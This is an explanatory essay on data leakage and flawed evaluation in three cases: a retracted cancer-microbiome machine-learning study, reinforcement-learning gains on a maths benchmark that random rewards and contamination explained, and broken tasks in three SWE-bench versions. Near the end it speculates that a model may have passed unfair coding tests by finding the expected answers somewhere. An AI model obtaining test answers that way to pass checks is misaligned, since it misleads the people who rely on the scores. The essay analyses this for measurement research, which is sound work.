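Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* on 11 March 2020 that machine learning could tell cancers apart by traces of bacterial and viral DNA in tumours and blood. The result was celebrated, but critics found that most of the microbes in the data had never been in the samples. *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024.

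### The classifiers and the company

The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US government collection of genetic sequences from tumours, blood and healthy tissue. Its builders wanted human DNA, but such samples can also contain a little microbial DNA. The data covered 18,116 samples from 10,481 patients with 33 types of cancer, according to the university's announcement, Buschman's *Microbial DNA in Patient Blood May be Tell-Tale Sign of Cancer* (2020). The team trained hundreds of models, most of which were between 95% and 100% accurate. Some identified the cancer from blood alone, and many still worked when the team excluded late-stage cases.

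The team also tested its own blood samples from 100 patients with prostate cancer, lung cancer or melanoma and 69 healthy volunteers. The models detected 86% of the lung cancers and produced no false positives. But the patients came from the university's cancer centre and the volunteers from an HIV research programme, so a sample's source matched its label, as in the COVID-19 X-ray collections. It is unknown whether the models' results depended on this.

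Knight and Poore applied for patents and co-founded a company, Micronoma, to develop a blood test. In January 2023, Micronoma announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had given its lung cancer test Breakthrough Device status, which speeds up development. By August the company had raised $17.5 million, according to The New York Times (2023). More than a dozen other studies had reused the team's processed data.

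### Human DNA counted as bacteria

The microbes themselves first made the critics suspicious. A virus known only from shrimp appeared to be a marker of adrenal tumours, and bacteria known only from seaweed appeared to be associated with bladder cancer. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) re-examined the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*. One of them, Steven Salzberg of Johns Hopkins University, runs a laboratory that had helped develop Kraken, the program the San Diego team used to identify microbes.

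Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments called "reads". The San Diego team discarded the reads that matched a reference human genome, then used Kraken to look up the rest in a database of 59,974 microbial genomes. An exact match of 31 DNA letters was enough to count a read as microbial. Human reads that get past the filter can therefore be counted as microbial if the database contains human DNA under a microbe's name. Many published bacterial genomes are unfinished drafts that contain human DNA mislabelled in this way.

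Gihawi and colleagues filtered 1,255 samples from three cancers again, using a more complete human genome. On average, between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads per sample had slipped through the original filter. They then recounted the microbes using a database that included the human genome and only finished bacterial genomes. These are the averages for the three most common bacteria in the original bladder cancer data:

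| Bacterium | Original reads per sample | Recounted reads per sample |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

Of the original bladder cancer counts of ten reads or more, 98.5% were at least ten times too high.

The critics also compared the leftover reads from one bladder tumour with every *Streptococcus* genome that was public in 2016 and got 1,434,287 matches, 98.1% of which were human DNA. When they added the human genome to the same database so that Kraken could recognise human reads, the number of *Streptococcus* matches fell to 10,792.

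### How a correction can reveal the label

False counts make the microbes' names meaningless, but they don't explain why the classifiers were so accurate. Gihawi and colleagues attributed the accuracy to the next step, in which the counts were statistically adjusted. Sequencing centres use different machines and methods, which create differences between groups of samples, known as batch effects. The San Diego team tried to remove these with a procedure called Voom-SNM and trained its models on the adjusted, or "normalised", values.

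The shrimp virus *Hepandensovirus* had two reads in one sample and none in the other 17,624. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. Classifying these 148 samples as adrenal cancer would catch 90% of the adrenal tumours. About half of the positive results would be wrong, but the models could combine many such values.

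An invented example shows how a correction can reveal the cancer type without ever receiving it. Two hospitals supply 100 kidney tumours and 100 lung tumours, and a certain virus has zero reads in all of them. The software takes logarithms, and because zero has no logarithm, it first adds 1 to every count. The virus now has the value $\log_2 1 = 0$ in every sample. Hospital A's machines report four times as many microbial reads overall as hospital B's, so the software subtracts $\log_2 4 = 2$ from all of hospital A's values:

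| | Kidney tumours | Lung tumours | Virus reads | Value before correction | Value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that predicts "kidney" for −2 and "lung" for 0 gets 180 of the 200 tumours right, while the raw counts allow no better than chance. The virus's corrected value identifies the hospital, which is a confounder here as it was for the chest X-rays. A randomly held-out test set would not expose the problem, because its samples went through the same correction. This is only one way the error could have arisen, and Gihawi and colleagues did not know exactly where the real procedure had gone wrong.

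To measure the overall effect, they selected 12,803 tumours and 66 kinds of microbe for which every raw count was zero, and replaced the zeros with the San Diego team's normalised values. They then used the original code to train a classifier on these values for each of 32 cancer types, which was in effect a partial-input baseline. Median sensitivity (the share of a cancer's cases that its classifier detected) was 94%, and median specificity (the share of other tumours it correctly rejected) was 90%. Fourteen classifiers did at least as well as the published ones, and the baseline as a whole kept most of the published performance.

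### The original team's defence

The San Diego team replied in February 2024 with *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues). They wrote that they had never given the normalisation procedure the cancer types. They also trained separate models on samples from each of seven sequencing centres. Models trained on raw counts did about as well as those trained on normalised values, and relied on similar microbes.

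This is good evidence that the models could score well without the normalisation. But human DNA had inflated the raw counts, and that DNA might itself differ between cancers or hospitals. The team acknowledged that the cancer types were unevenly spread across sequencing centres and hospitals, and that correcting for these could in theory have added information about the cancer type to the data. They considered the practical effect minimal because of the tests within sequencing centres, but those tests don't hold the hospital constant.

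The team found human sequences in only about 1% of the genomes in its database. It attributed the critics' lower counts mainly to their use of a newer human genome, which removes more human reads before the search. That genome did not exist when the team did the original work, so this is a fair defence of the team's choices in 2020. But the original counts still included human reads, because the additional reads that the newer genome removes are human too. The newer genome also does not explain the *Streptococcus* test, in which the critics kept the reads the same and changed only the database.

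Sepich-Poore and colleagues' strongest argument was a new analysis in which they used several human genomes to filter human DNA out of the samples, cleaned the microbial database, and kept only microbes with good evidence of being present. The average AUC for telling apart pairs of cancers among 24 types was 0.95 from tumours and 0.92 from blood. The critics' method of counting microbes, applied to the whole collection, gave 0.97 and 0.94.

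Misread human DNA is unlikely to explain these scores, but removing it leaves behind any bacteria that entered the samples in a hospital or laboratory. According to *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review, such contamination and batch effects can dominate in tumours and blood, which contain very little microbial DNA.

### Whether a zero can carry information

Two members of the team that wrote the defence challenged the critics' all-zero experiment in May 2025. Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, used a common transformation, the centred log-ratio. It compares a microbe's share of a sample, $x_i$, with the geometric mean of all the shares in that sample, $g(\mathbf{x})$:

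$$\text{CLR}(x_i) = \ln \frac{x_i}{g(\mathbf{x})}$$

The formula uses no labels and nothing from other samples, so it cannot leak the labels. Austin and Korem simulated two groups of 50 samples, including a microbe that was absent from every sample, and replaced its zeros with one millionth. The median of the samples' geometric means was 0.018 in one group and 0.0009 in the other. This gave the absent microbe a typical value of $\ln(0.000001/0.018) = -9.8$ in the first group and $\ln(0.000001/0.0009) = -6.8$ in the second. The microbe separated the groups perfectly because its value reflected the rest of the sample.

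Austin and Korem applied the formula to four microbes that Gihawi and colleagues had singled out, including the shrimp virus. Three took on values associated with a cancer type, although one of these had already differed in the raw data. The all-zero experiment therefore does not prove leakage, contrary to the critics' claim, but it shows that a model can score well using microbes that nobody detected, which undermines any biological interpretation of the signatures. In the cancer data, "the rest of the sample" also consisted largely of human DNA misidentified as microbial, a problem that Austin and Korem left out of their analysis.

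In *Reply to Austin and Korem*, Salzberg (2025) called their argument a straw man and stood by all the original findings, though he did not object to the theory. He challenged them to replicate the link between kidney cancer and *Thiorhodospira*, a bacterium known only from a Siberian soda lake. But Austin and Korem had already warned against interpreting such associations biologically.

### The retraction and the papers built on the data

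Gihawi and colleagues posted their analysis on 31 July 2023, nearly 41 months after the *Nature* paper, and a journal published it that October. *Nature* did not retract the paper until 26 June 2024, by which time it had 610 citations. Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024) reprints the notice. Expert reviewers had examined the criticisms and the team's replies and confirmed that the conclusions were "no longer supported".

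All the authors agreed to the retraction, four months after publishing their defence. Knight called the retraction warranted but still held that the main conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* later extended the critics' recount to 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer and reported that the original counts were often more than 1,000 times too high.

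Corrections to papers that had built on the work came more slowly. In December 2024, the journal *iMeta* published an *EXPRESSION OF CONCERN* (2024) about a study of adrenal cancer that had used the data, and the researchers agreed to repeat their analysis. Fifteen months after the *Nature* retraction, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025), in *Retraction Note*, withdrew a paper on predicting survival and drug response. They had reanalysed their data with updated methods and could not reproduce their results. A month later, *Correction* (Pentimalli, Krstic-Demonacos and colleagues, 2025) amended a paper on mesothelioma that had relied on the retracted article.

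The critics discredited the evidence that nearly every cancer has its own recognisable mixture of microbes, but they did not show that tumours contain no microbes. Human papillomavirus causes cervical cancer, and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* can cause stomach cancer. *The new microbiome on the block*, a 2025 overview, concludes that decades of experiments support the presence of microbes in at least a limited number of tumour types.

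### Leakage in other sciences

AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a newsletter post by Kapoor and Narayanan, gives a 2020 oncology paper in *Nature* with over 600 citations, evidently this one, as an example of leakage. The journal version of their survey, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sorts the eight types into three groups:

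| Problem | Types |
|---|---|
| Training and test data not kept apart | No test set; preparing both sets together; using both to choose the model's inputs; duplicates in both |
| Inputs the model should not have | Stand-ins for the answer, such as blood-pressure drugs when predicting high blood pressure |
| Test data that don't match the claim | Training on data from after the test period; related samples in both sets, such as scans of the same patient; an unrepresentative test sample |

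They use "leakage" broadly enough to include unrepresentative samples, as in Zech's pneumonia networks, where the remedy is external validation. The San Diego team normalised its training and test samples together, which fits the second type in the top row.

The civil-war studies show that such a step can look ordinary. Among 12 papers that had shared their complete code and data, Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage only in the four that favoured complex models over logistic regression. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, so information could pass between them. Two others had incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth had used stand-ins for the outcome. Correcting the errors reduced the complex model's lead in AUC from 0.14 to 0.01 in one paper and eliminated it in the other three.

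The journal version lowered the count of affected papers from 329 to 294. Kapoor and Narayanan have since kept a running list, which had 648 papers in 30 fields as of its May 2024 update. Of these, 156 came from a single review of 171 papers in legal research. The total can't be used to estimate the share of all research affected, because it depends on which fields have been reviewed. It is probably too low even for the fields covered, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The list includes neither the *Nature* cancer paper nor the studies that reused its data.

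## Mathematical reasoning: training gains that random rewards reproduced

In April 2025, researchers reported that a small language model had doubled its score on a mathematics benchmark after training on a single problem. Other papers that spring also claimed large gains from very little data or feedback. By July, critics had shown that random rewards could produce most of such a gain, and that several papers had reported starting scores that were too low. They also found that a popular model could recite many of the test questions. As in the cancer study, critics suspected leakage, in this case of test questions from public web pages into the model's training text.

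### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adjusts these probabilities using problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program gives a solution 1 point if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in the higher-scoring solutions more probable and those in the lower-scoring ones less probable. Nobody has to write out or grade the reasoning. The method became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its R1 model in January 2025.

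Most of the disputed papers used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each solution with the others for the same problem. If solution $i$ earned reward $r_i$, its tokens get a push of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

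### One problem, and then no information at all

Many of the papers tested Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised the smallest model's score from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on one problem, the same score they got by training it on 1,209 problems.

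Another problem that worked well as the only training example asked how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail. The supplied answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong, and the model already gave the more accurate 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts before training, so it can't have learned much mathematics from this problem. Wang and colleagues took the result as evidence that such models can already reason well before RLVR. They also raised the model's score by 27.4 points by training it only to vary its output more, without marking its answers.

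Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further in June. One of them was Yiping Wang, who had led the one-problem study. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 at the start, with five kinds of reward:

| Reward | What earned a point | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
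| Wrong | A wrong answer the model had often given | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward carries no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers produced a larger gain than random rewards, perhaps because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones. But these flawed rewards almost never helped models outside the Qwen family. OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers, and Meta's Llama models often got worse with random rewards. Shao and colleagues therefore advised researchers not to test new training methods on Qwen alone.

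### Why a coin toss can change a model

Shao and colleagues traced the gains from random rewards to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO that stops rewards from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved more than 20% from its value at the start of a round. The gains don't come from rewarding mostly correct solutions, because if most of the rewarded solutions are correct, so are most of the penalised ones, and their effects on the model cancel out on average.

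For a token with a probability of 2%, the limits are 1.6% and 2.4%, and training can easily reach both. For a token with a probability of 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which is impossible to reach. Clipping can therefore block further decreases in this token's probability but never increases, so the probability tends to rise over many rounds. When the team removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although single runs sometimes improved or got worse by chance.

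Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two actions that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever action the model was more likely to choose at the start, while an older algorithm, REINFORCE, did not.

Reinforcing a model's existing habits improves its score only if those habits lead to correct answers. Before RLVR, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those solutions right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code above 90%. When the team made the model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the Llama and OLMo models' scores.

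When the team ran the wrong-answer training with no points for solutions containing Python, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before, so code was not the whole explanation. Training could also strengthen the habit of avoiding endless repetition.

### Completing the test questions from memory

In July 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that contamination was the main cause. They gave models the first part of each test question and checked whether the models could write the rest. After seeing only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", a general Qwen model completed the question word for word, including its condition about 2 to the 24th power, and then answered it correctly.

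The table shows how often two models completed a question exactly from its first 60%. AMC and AIME are American school competitions.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, many of which nobody could solve without knowing the missing part. On LiveMathBench, whose questions were released after the model, it scored 2.0%. This is strong evidence that the MATH-500 questions were in its training text, probably with solutions.

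It doesn't show that random rewards worked by making the model recall those solutions, so Wu and colleagues tested this by training the model on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. With correct rewards, its average score rose above the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that disappeared on the longer problems, and rewarding wrong answers made the model much worse.

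Wu and colleagues concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came from contamination, not general mathematical strength. But long sums are very different from competition problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the model's MATH-500 solutions changed less during random-reward training than its arithmetic solutions did. The same was true with correct rewards, so this may only reflect a difference between the two kinds of problem.

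### Starting scores that were too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu considered a simpler explanation, that papers had understated the models' scores before training. They compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one-problem study, with the models' scores in Alibaba's reports or in independent tests. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model's score was lower than the untrained model's properly measured score.

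A model can score low because of a bad prompt, an unsuitable sampling temperature, a token limit that cuts solutions short, or a checker that fails to find the answer. RLVR can then raise the score just by adapting the model to the test's format.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the better starting score came from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, a study that Prabhu had co-written. They measured 64.3% on MATH-500, where Shao and colleagues had started from 49.4%. With random rewards, the model reached 49.4 + 21.4 = 70.8%. The gain changes as follows:

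$$70.8 - 49.4 = 21.4 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 70.8 - 64.3 = 6.5$$

The gain from rewarding correct answers falls from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from the format reward becomes a loss of 1.1 points. Using Hochlehnert and colleagues' starting score of 51.7% reduces the one-problem study's gain from 37.6 points to 21.9.

These subtractions mix two test procedures. The settings that raised the untrained model's score might also have raised the trained model's, in which case the true gain would be larger. Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release their trained models and every answer behind a reported score, so others could test both models the same way.

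*Spurious Rewards* itself contains a better comparison. The untrained model scored 49.4% with the default prompt and 68.8% with a paragraph of "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as placeholder text. Changing the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as the 21.4 points that random rewards had added. Better formatting can explain only part of this gain, because the share of answers the checker could read rose by only 5.2 points, from 78.9% to 84.1%.

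Shao's team responded to the criticism in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which said that the team's results held for several prompts. When trained with three different prompts, the model started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% but ended at similar scores, so the size of the gain depended on the prompt. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in a revised version of their paper that fixing the format might account for most of the improvement from some of their single problems, and for a large part of the gain from the full training set. They made an exception for problems such as the one about the sail.

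### Weighing the explanations

The low starting score explains most of the gain's size, but not why random rewards moved the model in a helpful direction. Clipping and the model's existing tendencies can explain that. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues made clipping their main explanation and stated that gains from random rewards need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

It is harder to tell how much contamination contributed to the gains. Random rewards raised the score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but the gains from useless rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions the model could not have seen. This fits Wu's account, though each AIME set has only 30 questions, so 10.2 points is about three questions. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it was not only recalling answers. It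 stopped using code when they reworded several problems, which suggests that it had learned methods tied to familiar wording.

Later studies have not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) located layers inside Qwen that seemed to switch on memorised answers. But it counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes the conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that random rewards can help without contamination. It also argues that its training problems did not overlap with Qwen's listed sources, but that doesn't rule out an overlap with the test problems.

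*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolated the role of earlier training by giving two versions of an OLMo model, from different stages of its development, the same solutions and the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, so the effect can't depend only on how many of the rewarded solutions were correct.

### Gains that correct rewards still produce

The correction applies to particular claims about very small or meaningless rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose measurements greatly weakened those claims, also found real gains from RLVR. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by other groups scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, against 64.3% for the starting model. On Minerva Math, which the model could hardly reproduce from memory, they scored between 30.1% and 34.9%, against 17.3%.

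Their scores on AIME 2025 barely changed. But Open Reasoner Zero, a general Qwen model trained with RLVR, averaged 15.7% on it over ten runs, while its starting model solved none of the problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that RLVR added little to most of the small models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

Newer experiments gave similar results. *Olmo 3* (2025) used random rewards as a control and found no gain on any benchmark, whereas correct rewards greatly improved the model's reasoning. The paper took the lack of gain as a sign that the training text was free of test questions, although a model without Qwen's habits might fail to gain even if its text was contaminated.

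In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), RLVR and related training raised a newer Qwen model's MATH-500 score from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0%. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%. Only 1.8% of answers had formatting errors before training, so better formatting can't explain the gain. Contamination might still have contributed, because Wu and colleagues found that this generation of Qwen models, too, could recite test questions.

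The accuracy of the rewards also matters, but more for some models than others. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that models trained on correct labels clearly outperformed those trained on partly wrong ones on three benchmarks, and that five newer algorithms did not recover the lost performance. According to *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen tolerated wrong labels on up to 70% of mathematics problems, but its performance on graph problems fell when 50% of the labels were wrong.

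In support of training on one problem, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a specially designed problem that improved results in physics, chemistry and biology more than larger datasets did. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links such surprising results to how well a model already suits the task.

Shao and colleagues saw their results as evidence that RLVR, at the scale of open research, mainly brings out abilities a model already has. In the arithmetic experiments of *Reasoning or Memorization?*, however, correct rewards made a model perform better than the best of its earlier attempts. Neither view implies that the abilities of current systems are an artifact of MATH-500. By late 2026, AI models had found proofs for open mathematical problems, which had no published solutions to memorise.

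## Software engineering: three versions of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, the best-known test of AI programming, measures whether a model can solve real problems in real software. Its tasks, like the mathematics questions, came from public web pages. AI companies have often quoted scores on it or its two successors when releasing new models. Critics found flaws in all three versions. Some flaws made the scores too high, as in the earlier cases, but many others made them too low.

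| | SWE-bench | Verified | Pro (public part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | October 2023 | August 2024 | September 2025 |
| Tasks | 2,294 | 500 | 731 |
| Languages | Python | Python | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript |
| Best score in the announcement | 1.96% (Claude 2) | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | 23.3% (GPT-5) |
| Best score by June 2026 | – | 95.5% | 80.3% |

### From a solved issue to a test item

Programmers who share code on the website GitHub keep a public record of how they fix it. Users report bugs or ask for features in posts called issues. A developer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the people who run the project can merge into the code. The changes often include new tests, short programs that check whether the software now behaves as it should.

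Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. For each, they ran the new tests on the code without the fix and then with it, and kept the task only if at least one test went from fail to pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

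The model receives the text of the issue and the old code, which averages 438,000 lines, but not the tests. It has to write a patch, a list of lines to change. To solve the task, the model's patch must pass the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, as well as the older tests, which check that nothing else has broken.

Developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so a test can fail a correct patch that works differently or pass a wrong one. The fixes were also public, so models might have memorised them. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models, which they considered promising. But Claude 2, the best of the models, solved fewer than 5% of either group, so the comparison was weak evidence about later models.

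### Verified: removing unfair tasks

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, but found that some tasks were almost impossible. One test required a warning in the exact words that developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and SWE-bench's creators repaired the benchmark. They had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each, and dropped any task in which at least one of the three found a serious problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

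GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the developers had removed impossible ones.

The screening mainly targeted flaws that lower scores. The developers rated whether an issue was too vague and whether its tests would fail valid solutions. They could mention tests that were too easy to pass, but did not rate this separately. OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

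In October 2024, two months after Verified appeared, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) reported flaws that raise scores in *SWE-Bench+*. They read 251 patches that had passed the original benchmark's tests, all written by GPT-4 working as an agent that could open files and run commands. In 82 cases, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. In another 78, the tests passed a patch that was wrong, incomplete or in a different place from the developers' fix. Excluding both groups lowered the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%.

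That comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. The 12.47% represents 286 patches, 35 of which the researchers did not read because the records didn't confirm that every test passed. If only the 251 they read are counted, the score falls from 10.9% to 4.0%. Some of the leaked solutions may also have appeared only in the comments, which are not part of the input that Jimenez and colleagues describe. Still, Verified had the same weakness. Aleithan and colleagues considered 62 of the agent's 112 passes on it suspicious, 37 of them because of leaked solutions.

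### Flawed tests in Verified

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

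$$0.594 \times 138 \approx 82 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{82}{500} = 16.4\%$$

At least 16.4% of Verified was therefore flawed. The engineers didn't audit the other 362 tasks. o3 solved those consistently, so they can't have been impossible, but some may have had weak tests.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One of these tasks came from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code that can also draw diagrams of a program. In the issue, a user asked for the diagrams to include type information written in the code. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, and the test file loads that function by name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails, because the test file stops with an error before checking any diagrams.

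Another 26 tasks had tests for things that weren't mentioned in the issue. One of these tasks came from a pull request that fixed three bugs, but the task described only one. The last seven tasks had other problems.

If all 82 tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. But by June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 95.5% (R&D World, 2026). That is about 23 failures in 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 59 of the 82. A model might sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or remember it from its training data.

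### Fixes recalled from memory

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new option that the issue didn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of Django, a popular web framework, had introduced that option.

The company then used GPT-5 to probe three models about every task in Verified, for up to 15 turns each. Given part of one issue's title, GPT-5.2 reproduced the code of the fix. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, described the issue and reproduced the changed lines. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines that a fix had affected, along with the programmer's comment above them.

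These are selected examples, and OpenAI did not say how often the models managed this. The Claude example is weaker than the others because the fix only deleted the lines that Claude quoted. Those lines were already in the public code, so Claude could have known them without seeing the fix.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much this familiarity raised scores. They disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing its behavior. Four models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points on Verified. On tasks newer than the models, the same disguise did not lower scores, although the models needed more steps. The drop on Verified therefore probably came from the loss of familiar cues rather than from the disguise making the tasks harder.

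Three of the four models were small and cheap, so the effect on leading models may differ. A model could also do better on a project it knows without having seen the answer, just as a programmer who had worked on Django for years would find its bugs faster.

### Pro: written requirements and less familiar code

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released five months earlier. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to Pro, as it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

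Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, had tried to address both contamination and over-strict tests. They took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which restrict how others may reuse the code, hoping this would keep AI companies from training on it. They also bought private code from startups. Of the 1,865 tasks, they published only 731. For each task, people wrote detailed requirements and, where necessary, listed the names that the tests expected, which would have solved the `get_annotation` problem. The tasks were also bigger, with developers' fixes averaging 107 lines, compared with 33 in the original benchmark.

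OpenAI's check found some contamination in Pro, but much less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But the day after OpenAI's recommendation, an outside critic posted an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, done with Claude's help, and judged Pro to be much worse than Verified. Many of the tests barely checked the relevant feature. One task said that users should be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one. In another, the tests enforced a mistake that the developers corrected only later, so a correct patch would fail. The written requirements often included details that no test checked.

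OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decision and classified 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and classified 249 as broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose instructions specified one space while the test required two. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

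OpenAI had an interest in this result. According to R&D World, the 80.3% was the score of Anthropic's Mythos 5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6%. But the outside critic had found similar problems months earlier, and Scale AI later made extensive repairs to the benchmark.

A score of 80.3% is hard to explain if 30% of the tasks are broken. It means 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if every failure was on a broken task, the number of broken tasks that Mythos 5 passed was at least

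$$200 - 144 = 56 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 249 - 144 = 105$$

depending on whose count is right. Some of these passes are no mystery, because a task with weak tests is broken but easy to pass. Weak tests were the main problem in about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. That leaves 170 or 180 tasks with flaws that tend to make correct solutions fail, and Mythos 5 must have passed at least 26 or 36 of them. It may have guessed what the tests wanted, remembered it or found it somewhere.

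### Flaws that lower scores and flaws that raise them

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired version that Scale AI and Reflection AI released in October 2026. The companies repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. When engineers rewrote a task's instructions, a colleague who hadn't seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone.

| Main flaw | Tasks repaired or discarded | Usual effect on scores |
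|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or set-up | 247 | lowers |
| Tests required something unstated | 141 | lowers |
| Instructions contradicted the tests | 15 | lowers |
| Tests too weak | 34 | raises |
| Instructions gave away the solution | 22 | raises |
| Other | 21 | unclear |

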